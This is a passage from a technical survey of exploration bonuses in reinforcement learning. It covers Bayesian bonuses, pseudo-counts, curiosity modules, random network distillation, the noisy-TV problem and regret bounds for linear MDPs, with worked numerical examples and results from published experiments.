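With δ = 0.05, this is 2.6/√n after a thousand tries, 2.7/√n after a million and 2.8/√n after a billion, so β needs to grow, but only very slowly.

Another option is to let the agent recover from its mistakes. UCB1, a bandit algorithm that *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) discusses, has the logarithm of time in its bonus, so the bonus grows for any arm the agent stops pulling. Like UCRL2, UCB1 would eventually return to the risky arm, but it would also return to arms that really are worse.

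### Optimal for the problem, or for a prior and a horizon

Whether dropping the better arm counts as a failure depends on what the agent is meant to achieve. The PAC-MDP guarantee compares the agent with the best policy for the actual problem. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each problem the agent might be facing. The agent updates these probabilities as it gathers data. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward over the agent's remaining time, averaged over the possible problems.

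Suppose a new machine either pays 1 on every pull or never pays, and the agent gives it a 10% chance of paying. The alternative is again a safe 0.45. One pull would show which kind of machine it is, but the agent gives up 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 in expected reward by making it. If the machine pays, the agent gains 0.55 on each later pull, so the expected gain is 0.055 times the number of pulls remaining after the first. That is 0.385 with eight pulls in total and 0.33 with seven, so the agent should try the machine only if it has at least eight pulls in total.

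An agent that runs forever may also be right never to try the machine. With discounting, the effective number of later pulls is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 but only 5.7 for γ = 0.85. At γ = 0.85, taking the safe 0.45 forever is Bayes-optimal, meaning it is the best policy given what the agent knows. If the machine pays, this policy is worth 3.0 when 6.7 was available, and the agent will never observe anything that shows this.

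The economists Easley and Kiefer proved a general version of this in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988), for a decision-maker who discounts the future and can sacrifice reward now for information. The decision-maker's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth, and complete learning is optimal only in some cases. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Jacko's survey of two-armed problems, divides the field in a similar way. One school requires the agent to eventually identify the better arm and treats the reward lost along the way as secondary. In two others, the value of learning depends on the horizon or the discount factor.

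A broader prior does not remove the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a theorem by Orseau about priors that cover every computable environment. The Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops taking an exploratory action. Another environment behaves identically up to that time and then changes so that the action becomes worthwhile, and there the agent remains suboptimal forever. The same agent would learn to act optimally on the history of a different policy that explored enough.

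The Bayes-optimal policy need not resemble the best policy for any of the possible problems. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) proves this for agents without memory. In its example, one switching action is best in the first problem and another is best in the second. Each does so badly in the wrong problem that its average reward is negative, so the best memoryless policy is to stay put for a reward of zero, which is optimal in neither problem.

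### The Bayesian Exploration Bonus

Computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly is rarely practical. Jacko managed it for two arms and up to 4,440 pulls on a computer with 31 GB of memory, but in a problem with many states the number of beliefs the agent might come to hold is far too large. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), replaces that calculation with a bonus. If b is the agent's current belief and b′ its belief after one more observation, the Bayes-optimal value with H steps to go is

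V*_H(b, s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | b, s, a) · V*_{H−1}(b′, s′) }

and BEB uses

Ṽ_H(b, s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + β/(1 + n(s, a)) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | b, s, a) · Ṽ_{H−1}(b, s′) }.

The first equation accounts for the value of information, because the agent's later choices depend on the updated belief b′. The second keeps the belief fixed while the agent plans, and the bonus makes up for the missing value of information. The count n(s, a) includes imaginary observations that represent the prior.

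A bonus of order 1/n is enough in BEB because it has to cover only what the agent could gain by learning more within the next H steps. The bonus in MBIE-EB has to cover the difference between the estimate and the truth, which is typically of order 1/√n. In BEB, one further observation can change the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. Since no value exceeds H and there are H steps, β = 2H² makes the bonus large enough to keep the planned value from falling below the Bayes-optimal one.

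In their first theorem, Kolter and Ng conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BEB is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm stops updating its belief about a state-action pair once the pair's count exceeds 4H³/ε. Kolter and Ng compare their bound with S²AH⁶/ε³ for standard PAC-MDP algorithms. Their bound is smaller, but near-Bayes-optimality is an easier standard to meet than the PAC-MDP one.

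On a chain of five states, BEB earned more than MBIE-EB when each used its best β. The best β was 2.5 for both, but BEB's theorem would require 72. Kolter and Ng saw little sign of BEB settling on a bad policy in this test. They found that a strong but mistaken prior hurt it, because the prior's imaginary observations shrink the bonus when the agent has most to learn.

### BOLT

Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, report errors, which they consider fixable, in Kolter and Ng's proof for BEB. The extended version of their paper gives a new proof for endless, discounted problems, with a bound of about SAH⁴/(ε²(1 − γ)²) steps, where H is how far ahead the agent plans.

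Their own algorithm, BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions), has no bonus. For each action, the agent picks the next state it would most like to reach and plans as if it had already seen the action lead there η extra times. With η = H, the values are never below the Bayes-optimal ones, because the agent could make at most H real observations within its planning horizon, and none could be more favourable than the imaginary ones. The bound improves to about SAH²/(ε²(1 − γ)²), but each planning update takes S times as much computation.

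BOLT's optimism fades as fast as BEB's. In the two-armed example, adding η imaginary successes changes the estimate from k/n to (k + η)/(n + η), an increase of at most η/n. With η = 1 and no prior observations, three successes in ten tries give an estimate of 4/11, or 0.36, and the agent drops the better arm as before. Kolter and Ng's argument therefore applies to BOLT too. BOLT is close to Bayes-optimal, but it may never find the task-optimal policy.

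Araya-López and colleagues compared the algorithms on the five-state chain, where the agent gets the most reward by moving to the far end and staying there, but each action has a 20% chance of having the opposite effect. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 steps. The first column uses a prior in which every transition is a separate unknown, and the second uses one in which all actions share a single unknown chance of slipping.

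| Algorithm | Separate unknowns | One shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 230.2 | 366.1 |
| BEB, β = 1 | 343.0 | 365.9 |
| BEB, β = 150 | 165.2 | 366.5 |
| BOLT, η = 7 | 289.6 | 367.9 |
| BOLT, η = 150 | 278.7 | 366.6 |

With a well-informed prior, the bonus made almost no difference. Without one, a small bonus helped a great deal, but BEB with β = 150 did worse than an agent with no bonus. BOLT was much less sensitive to its own parameter, η, which its theorem requires to be roughly 150.

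### Actions that start with low estimates

All these algorithms assume the agent gives untried actions a fair chance. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, show how easily this assumption fails. MBIE-EB assigns untried actions the highest possible value, but Q-learning with a neural network usually starts with estimates around zero. A bonus paid as extra reward after an action raises the estimates of actions the agent has tried, but doesn't directly raise the estimates of untried ones.

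Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. Both estimates start at zero, so the agent picks its first action at random. With probability 1/2 it picks the worse one and gets stuck, like the agent in the corridor with the tempting top exit, and receives 0.9 less reward per step forever. No schedule for shrinking the bonus helps, because the worse action's estimate never falls below 0.1 while the better one's stays at zero, and a larger bonus only widens the gap.

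Starting the network with high estimates doesn't solve this either, since training on a few actions also changes the estimates for the rest in unpredictable ways. The researchers' algorithm, OPIQ, keeps the optimism outside the network. Whenever it compares actions, including when it estimates the value of the next state, it uses

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M,

where N is the number of tries and M sets how quickly the extra term fades. An untried action gets the full C, which the designer can set to the highest possible value. In tabular problems with M ≥ 1, OPIQ has a regret bound of the same order as the Q-learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues with its simpler bonus.

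OPIQ also keeps the 1/√n bonus in the reward, and the proof depends on it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, the other always gives 0.05, and the agent uses only the extra term, with C = 1 and M = 2. With probability 66%, the first action fails on its first four tries. Its value is then 1/25 = 0.04, below the other action's reward, so the agent never takes it again. This is the two-armed problem again, with optimism that fades before the agent has enough data.

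Rashid and colleagues tested agents in a maze with a single reward at the goal. An agent that relied only on the bonus in its reward to explore failed to find the goal, but it succeeded when they also added the extra term to its choice of actions, with no other change. Removing the bonus from the full algorithm made learning noticeably worse, even though the maze had no randomness for the bonus to guard against. They suspect that the bonus makes the values easier to learn.

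Once the agents in these examples settle on a policy, any bonus they still receive is too small to explain their choices. They maximise their estimate of task reward, but that estimate is wrong for an action they no longer take. A vanishing bonus eventually stops biasing the objective, but the converged policy is task-optimal only if the agent learns enough about the alternatives before it stops trying them.

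## What changes when neural networks estimate novelty?

The bonuses in these proofs are of little use to an agent that learns from images, because it almost never sees the same image twice. Two screens of an Atari game may differ only in the position of one enemy, but a table of counts has a separate entry for each. If the agent has seen a million screens once each, every count is 1 and every bonus is the same size. A new screen has a count of zero, even if it looks almost identical to thousands the agent has already seen.

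Researchers instead train a model, often a neural network, and use it to estimate how unfamiliar a state is. The bonus then depends on how the model learns as well as on where the agent has been. If the bonus stays high where nothing is left to learn, it keeps distorting the mixed objective. If it falls before the agent has explored enough, the agent may settle on a bad policy, as the slot machine agent did when it dropped the better arm.

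### Pseudo-counts

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) derives a substitute for the count from a density model, which is trained on the states the agent has seen and assigns a probability to every possible state. A new state can therefore get a fairly high probability if it resembles familiar ones.

Write ρ for the probability the model assigns to a state now, and ρ′ for the probability it would assign after training on that state once more. If one more example raises the probability a lot, the model probably had little data on states like it. To turn this jump into a number of visits, suppose the probabilities came from ordinary counting, with N̂ visits to the state out of n̂ visits in total. One more visit would add 1 to both:

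ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Substituting N̂ = ρn̂ into the equation for ρ′ gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Bellemare and colleagues call N̂ the pseudo-count. If the extra example raises the probability from ρ = 0.010 to ρ′ = 0.012, the pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988/0.002, or about 4.9, and a bonus of 1/√N̂ is about 0.45. If it raises the probability only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is about 0.10. Their Atari experiments used a bonus of β/√(N̂ + 0.01) with β = 0.05. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when the pseudo-count is zero.

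"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The test policy waited for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000 frames, then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited, because waiting at the start and reaching the far side look partly alike. The true counts were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these, and the ratio between them also differed from the true ratio.

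### How closely pseudo-counts follow true counts

Bellemare and colleagues prove a theorem about the ratio of the pseudo-count N̂ to the true count N as the number of observations goes to infinity. It assumes that the fraction of time the agent spends in each state approaches a limit, μ. The model's probability for the state, divided by the state's observed frequency, must also approach a limit, r. Finally, each new visit raises both the model's probability and the observed frequency, and the ratio of these two increases must approach a limit ṙ that is greater than zero. Then

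N̂/N → (r/ṙ) · (1 − μr)/(1 − μ).

If the model ends up with the right probabilities, then r = 1 and the ratio is 1/ṙ. If such a model reacts to each visit twice as strongly as a frequency table does, its estimated count is half the true count, which makes the bonus about 1.4 times as large. As long as r is also positive, the bonus 1/√N̂ fades at the same rate as 1/√N, up to a factor that may differ from state to state. For a table of counts with a small constant added to each entry, the factor is exactly 1 in every state the agent keeps visiting with positive frequency.

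A model can easily violate the condition on ṙ even if its probabilities are correct. Consider a model that moves its probability for the state it has just seen a fraction α of the way towards 1, and shrinks all its other probabilities by the same fraction. The pseudo-count of a state with probability ρ is then ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 1/n after n observations, the model is an ordinary frequency table. Bellemare and colleagues give α = n^(−2/3) as an example that violates the condition. After a million observations, a state with probability 0.01 has a true count of 10,000 but a pseudo-count of about 100, so its bonus is ten times too large, although the bonus still goes to zero. If α instead stays at 0.001, the state's pseudo-count stays at about 10 and its bonus at about 0.32, no matter how often the agent returns.

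*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses the neural network PixelCNN as its density model, notes that the model's learning rate must decay over time. If the rate is held constant, a bonus that would otherwise vanish may persist.

The theorem doesn't cover the agent's policy. If an agent keeps changing its behaviour, the fraction of time it spends in each state may never settle. A pseudo-count that is too high by a constant factor can also make the bonus too small to cover estimation error.

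A separate theorem relates pseudo-counts to information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. For a mixture of density models in which no model lowers a state's probability after training on that state, the information gain is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. Bellemare and colleagues combine this bound with Kolter and Ng's result on bonuses that shrink as 1/n, and conclude that an agent whose bonus is proportional to information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. They recommend a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ instead.

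### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Another approach is to reward the agent for reaching situations it cannot predict. The simplest version predicts the next image and uses the error as the bonus. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, illustrate the problem with this version using leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they are irrelevant to it.

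Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts a summary of the image instead. An encoder network turns each screen s into a list of numbers, its features φ(s). An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive screens, s and s′, and predicts which action a the agent took between them. The encoder learns together with the inverse model, so it has to represent whatever helps to identify the action, and it gains nothing from representing leaves. A forward model then receives φ(s) and a and produces a prediction φ̂(s′) of the next screen's features. The bonus is the forward model's error:

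b = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η sets the scale, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared errors over all features.

The forward model's error can be large because it has seen few similar transitions, which is what the designer wants to measure, or because the outcome is random. If a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. That feature alone adds 0.125η to the bonus at every such transition, however long training continues.

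Another difficulty is that the encoder keeps learning during training, so the forward model has to predict features whose meaning is changing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, also point out that the features may leave out important parts of the world that the agent cannot immediately affect. They compared the learned encoder with one that had fixed random weights. Agents that received only the curiosity bonus outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of Atari games with the learned encoder and in 70% with the random one.

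### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses a frozen random network too, but the agent's actions play no part in the prediction. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a target network f, which turns an observation x into a list of numbers using random weights that never change. A predictor network f̂ sees the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus is

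b = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output is arbitrary. The predictor trains only on observations the agent has collected, so its error tends to be low on familiar observations and high on unfamiliar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

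"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, a random target, a model that is too weak or lacks the necessary information, and a training process that fails to find the best available predictor. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND removes randomness from the target, because its target network f always gives the same output for the same observation. Designers can also choose a predictor capable of representing f. The remaining causes of error are lack of data and imperfect training.

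*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested pseudo-counts, ICM and RND in the same Atari agent. Bonuses that helped in Montezuma's Revenge often lowered scores in games that need little exploration.

### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers usually illustrate the problem of irreducible randomness with a television that shows static or switches channels at random. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can sit in front of it and collect the bonus forever. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to the first curiosity methods of the early 1990s. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) analyses ICM in a case where the error is highest in front of the TV and never falls there, so the agent maximises the total reward by staying in front of the TV.

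ICM's encoder is meant to filter out such noise, and it can if the screen changes regardless of what the agent does. But if the agent has a remote control, a new picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button. The inverse model then benefits from features that describe the screen, and the forward model cannot predict those features.

In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a TV whose channel the agent could change. Learning slowed drastically with both the learned and the random encoder. In long enough runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the TV delayed the task-optimal policy but did not always prevent it.

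An agent can also find its own source of noise. For the RND paper, Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a forward-prediction bonus and an otherwise identical setup to RND. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. After training converged, the agent moved back and forth between two rooms. These repeats make it impossible to predict near the boundary whether the next step will take the agent into the other room, so the prediction error there never disappears.

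RND avoids this problem because it doesn't predict which room comes next. It is still vulnerable if the observations contain noise. The target has a fixed output for each picture of static, but every picture is new, so the predictor may never learn to match the target on all of them. A TV that switched between ten fixed pictures would stop producing a bonus once the predictor had learned all ten.

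*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares RND applied to the agent's position with RND applied to pixels in a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. There is no task reward, and the experiment measures how well a model learns to predict the patterns in the left half. With RND applied to position, the model's final error was 2.22, slightly lower than the 2.35 it reached with random movement. RND applied to pixels drew the agent to the noisy half, and the error was 6.84. RND's performance therefore depends heavily on the input the designer chooses.

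The pixels don't affect exact visit counts for each cell, but the count bonus also did badly, with an error of 5.59. It rewards a rarely visited cell whether or not there is anything to learn there. Pseudo-counts from a density model of images have a further problem, since every noisy image may look new. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes more generally that noisy regions reliably produce both surprise and novelty.

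### Bonuses that fade too early, too late or not at all

A learned bonus can differ from the agent's real uncertainty even in a deterministic world, because a forward model that is too small for its task keeps making errors. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues say that a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or hidden information can cause the same problem as a noisy TV. RND is less exposed because its predictor can in principle match the target perfectly. With pseudo-counts, a crude density model makes the ratio of pseudo-counts to true counts wrong, as in Freeway.

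Neural networks can also forget, because training on new data can make their predictions worse on old data, whereas a visit count never goes down. Bhaskara and Wang argue that this can happen with curiosity bonuses that consider only the latest transition, since the agent has no reason to maintain what it learned earlier. If the error on familiar states rises again, so does the bonus, and the agent may return to places it had finished exploring. The same could happen with RND, whose predictor also learns from the agent's changing stream of data. Bhaskara and Wang didn't measure forgetting separately, so it's unclear how much it contributes to persistent bonuses.

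Conversely, a network can generalise too well. If the RND predictor learns to imitate the target everywhere, the bonus disappears even in states the agent has never visited. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) calls this a serious drawback of RND, along with RND's dependence on how the designer initialises the random network. Burda and colleagues acknowledged that the predictor could always learn to copy the target perfectly, but reported that ordinary training didn't find this solution in their test with handwritten digits. That test was short compared with a long training run, which gives the predictor far more opportunity to adapt. Pseudo-counts generalise by design, so an agent can have a positive pseudo-count for a state it has never seen. This is useful if the unseen state resembles known ones in every way that matters for the task, but harmful if a small visual difference,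 such as a key on the floor, matters a great deal.

Designers can also unintentionally keep a bonus from fading when they rescale it. Prediction errors vary in size between games and during training, so in both papers Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by σ, a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum. This effectively changes the bonus weight from β to β/σ. As the errors shrink, σ shrinks and the effective weight grows.

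How much this matters depends on how quickly the running estimate forgets old data. Suppose the standard deviation after k updates is 1/√k, and the estimate weights all past updates equally. Ignoring changes in the mean, the estimated variance after k updates is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k. After a million updates, the estimated standard deviation is 0.0038, while the true current value is 0.001. The original bonus has shrunk by a factor of 1,000, but the rescaled bonus has shrunk by a factor of less than 4. If the estimate used only recent data, the rescaled bonus would hardly shrink at all. Burda and colleagues describe the RND bonus as disappearing over time in their experiments, so rescaling did not cancel the decline there. Pathak and colleagues' formula for ICM and Bellemare and colleagues' Atari bonus use a constant factor, which doesn't cause this problem.

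### Values that lag behind the bonus

Even if the bonus is zero, the agent's decisions may reflect earlier bonuses, because it chooses actions using estimates of future reward that it learned from those bonuses.

In square 3 of the corridor, going down is worth 1.00 and going up 0.81. Suppose a large bonus for going up has vanished, but the agent's estimate of that action's value is still 1.0 too high. If each new try removes a tenth of the remaining excess, the agent has to go up 16 more times before the excess falls below the 0.19 gap and the agent switches to going down. In a longer problem, the correction also has to travel back through all the states that lead to square 3.

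The agent eventually corrects this error, because it keeps taking the action it overrates and finding that the bonus is gone. But many agents also learn from stored experience. If half the stored examples still include a bonus of 1 and the agent samples all the examples equally often, its estimate settles near 0.5 instead of zero. *CIG-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to locate a source from noisy measurements, warns that reusing examples with high curiosity rewards late in training can encourage excessive exploration. In tabular Q-learning, Jin and colleagues' learning rate limits how much weight old bonuses keep, but a neural network trained on stored data has no such guarantee.

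Networks may also become less able to learn new values as training goes on. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a method for predicting how much novelty lies ahead, and adds a penalty that helps the networks keep adapting as the novelty signal changes. The penalty was important for reliable exploration in the paper's experiments.

A bonus for entering an unfamiliar room may also fade before the agent has learned to get there. Burda and colleagues compared RND agents that learned from different numbers of parallel copies of the game, adjusting the predictor's training so that the bonus faded at the same rate. Agents with more copies, and so more data for each policy update, achieved higher returns. The researchers stress that the agent has to exploit these rewards before they fade, because they lead to other new states.

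### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that once an RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and climbed on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game.

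Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and maintain, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus. They didn't run an experiment to test this. The agent wasn't necessarily giving up task reward it knew how to get, since it danced only after collecting that reward. When there is no other reward it knows how to get, even a small bonus determines what it does.

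The way Burda and colleagues combined the rewards may weaken the agent's incentive to avoid danger. The agent estimates the value of future task reward and future bonuses separately, then adds the two estimates. The task estimate stops at the end of the game while the bonus estimate continues into the next one, so an agent that dies loses the rest of that game's task reward but can still expect new bonuses. They chose this deliberately, because an agent whose future bonuses ended at death might avoid risky manoeuvres that lead to new rooms. They also discounted the two rewards differently, usually with γ = 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. The agent was therefore not maximising the simple mixed objective, in which both rewards share one discount factor and one endpoint.

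### What the best policy for a bonus leaves out

These problems all concern learned estimates, but an exact calculation of novelty can also mislead an agent. The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues involves no neural network, yet an agent maximising a count-based bonus there plays with the display and skips the inspection that would reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent then alternates between observing the display and observing the alarm.

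Each observation has a label from 0 to 3. The count bonus comes from a density model that adds 1 to the count of every label. The pseudo-count for a label the agent has seen N times is therefore exactly N + 1, and the bonus for seeing it again is 1/√(N + 1).

After inspection, the display always shows 0, and the alarm also gives 0 except when it rings. Over 64 steps, nearly all the observations have the same label, and the bonuses add up to about 15. An agent that plays can press a button that makes the display show 2 or 3 at random. This spreads its observations over three labels, and its bonuses add up to about 23. The problem arises even though the individual bonuses fade in both cases, because playing earns more bonus before they do.

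Viteri and colleagues obtain a similar result for two prediction rewards. One is surprise, −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed, and the other is −q. The agent's forecasts are exactly right given its beliefs, so there is no approximation error. At startup, both choices yield an average of two bits of surprise. Afterwards, the active display yields one bit at each display step, although the agent knows exactly how the display works, and the dark display yields none. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, all the maximising policies skip the inspection.

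The agent can't make up for this later, because no finite period of silence can show that the alarm will never ring. Rewarding information gain, measured by changes in the agent's beliefs about the alarm, does lead the agent to inspect at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Without discounting, every policy yields the same expected total of two bits of information over an unlimited future, so this reward no longer favours inspection.

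These results concern the best policies for particular bonus objectives, and Viteri and colleagues explicitly make no claim about training performance. A learning algorithm might inspect the machine many times before it converges, and its training data would then contain information that the final policy no longer collects. They also did not analyse ICM or RND.

### Recent attempts to make curiosity robust to noise

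One old idea is to reward the reduction in prediction error instead of the error itself. Static is hard to predict, but a model doesn't get better at predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) develops this idea into Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). An additional network estimates the error that the previous version of the model would have made. The bonus is this estimate minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale.

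Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. Their proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent and of constant size, and they say the theorems are hard to analyse without that assumption. A model can also stop improving because its training has stalled, and then the bonus would disappear too early.

In one test, a car had to explore a valley, and the researchers divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows the average percentage of bins each agent visited.

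| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error in inverse-model features, as in ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The ICM-style bonus was among the best without noise but the worst of these four with it, as one would expect when the agent triggers the noise. Adding noise hurt LPM the least, but without noise LPM explored less than two of the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the LPM bonus faded as the agent exhausted the familiar rooms, then jumped when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps. A bonus that seems to have vanished can therefore return.

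Bhaskara and Wang set the bonus to the model's current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. The estimate comes from a "critic" network, which learns to predict the model's error just after each update. In the noisy half of their grid, no model can get its error below about 7.07 on average. The critic's estimate came within 5% of this after 400 of the 35,000 steps, so visits to the noisy cells soon stopped earning a bonus. The model's final error on the learnable half was 1.86, compared with 2.22 for RND applied to positions and 2.94 for a simple learning-progress bonus. The critic also counts errors that a small model cannot reduce as part of the noise, which addresses the problem of limited capacity. The evidence so far comes only from this grid.

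The disagreement bonus in the table relies on training several models on the same data. Where the agent has little experience, their predictions differ. Where the outcome is random but familiar, their predictions all approach the same average, so the disagreement shrinks even though each model still makes errors. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, extend this to an agent that plans 15 steps ahead. Their bonus subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already cover, so the agent can't earn the full bonus each time it revisits the same uncertain junction. In small grid worlds, their method and an earlier disagreement method still solved the tasks when a noisy TV was present, while ICM, RND and the other methods without an ensemble almost never did. Without the TV, one of the methods that lacked an ensemble solved one task about twice as often as theirs.

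*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) instead bases the bonus on representations of how states follow one another in time. Its agent visited every cell of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region. Most of these tests measure how widely an agent explores or how accurate its model becomes, so they show that the agent avoids getting stuck on noise, but not that its final policy is optimal for a task. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, there is still no settled way to learn noise-robust features for a surprise bonus, especially when the agent's own actions cause the noise.

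*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) focuses on how the bonus fades. It changes RND so that the target's output is a random sample from a normal distribution, and derives the bonus from statistics of those samples, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus converges. The calculation treats the distributions for different states as independent, but the paper acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, since a single neural network produces them all and similar states may get similar distributions.

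## Which guarantees survive outside small problems?

The tabular proofs rely on a separate count for every state and action, and there is no comparable proof for a neural network's novelty estimate. Theorists have extended the guarantees to several problems with huge or infinite state spaces, where known structure lets an agent calculate how much it can infer from past experience about a situation it has never met. Each extension relies on assumptions about that structure, which rarely hold for the networks people use in practice.

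### Counting along features

Suppose the designer can describe each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(s, a), and every action value is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent then has only d weights to learn for each step of the episode, however many states there are. To track what it knows, it keeps the matrix

Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all past tries, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant, the regulariser, which keeps Λ invertible. The bonus is

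β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ).

Ordinary counting is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Each try of a pair then adds 1 to that pair's diagonal entry of Λ. After n tries the entry is n + λ, and the bonus is β/√(n + λ).

When pairs share features, experience with one pair also lowers the bonus for others. Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the agent has made 99 tries, all with features (1, 0). An untried action with the same features gets a bonus of β/10, one with features (0, 1) gets β, and one with features (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.61β. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ, which is about 2.7 for the action with features (0.8, 0.6).

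Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits the weights by least squares, so that the predicted values match the observed reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. It then adds the bonus and caps the result at the episode length H. With λ = 1 and β of order dH, up to logarithms, regret over T steps is with high probability at most of order

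√(d³H³T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The numbers of states and actions don't appear. In a tabular problem, though, d equals the number of state-action pairs, and the bound is then much worse than the best tabular one. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20-step episodes it is about 180 times larger. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later reduced the bound by a factor of √(dH), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

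The proof requires a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in φ. This is a stronger assumption than linear optimal values. The agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to infer what one action leads to from the results of others, and linear transitions make that inference valid. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement could be strong in practice. They also show that, under mild conditions, Bellman's equation turns linear value functions into linear value functions for every policy only if the MDP is linear.

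As in the tabular case, low regret doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, though a policy chosen at random from the run probably is. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a stronger result for problems with a positive minimum action gap, where every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount. LSVI-UCB's expected regret then grows only as d³H⁵ ln T divided by the gap, ignoring smaller factors. As with UCRL2, the bound still allows rare mistakes to continue forever.

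### When the features are only roughly right

Real problems are seldom exactly linear, so Jin and colleagues also analyse problems where the rewards and transition probabilities are within ζ of a linear MDP. This adds a term of order ζdHT to the regret bound. The term grows in proportion to time, so the bound on average loss no longer falls to zero with more experience.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra loss per episode is ζdH², which can be large even when ζ is small. With d = 10 features, H = 20 steps per episode and ζ = 0.001, the extra loss is 4 out of a possible 20. At ζ = 0.005 it reaches the full 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

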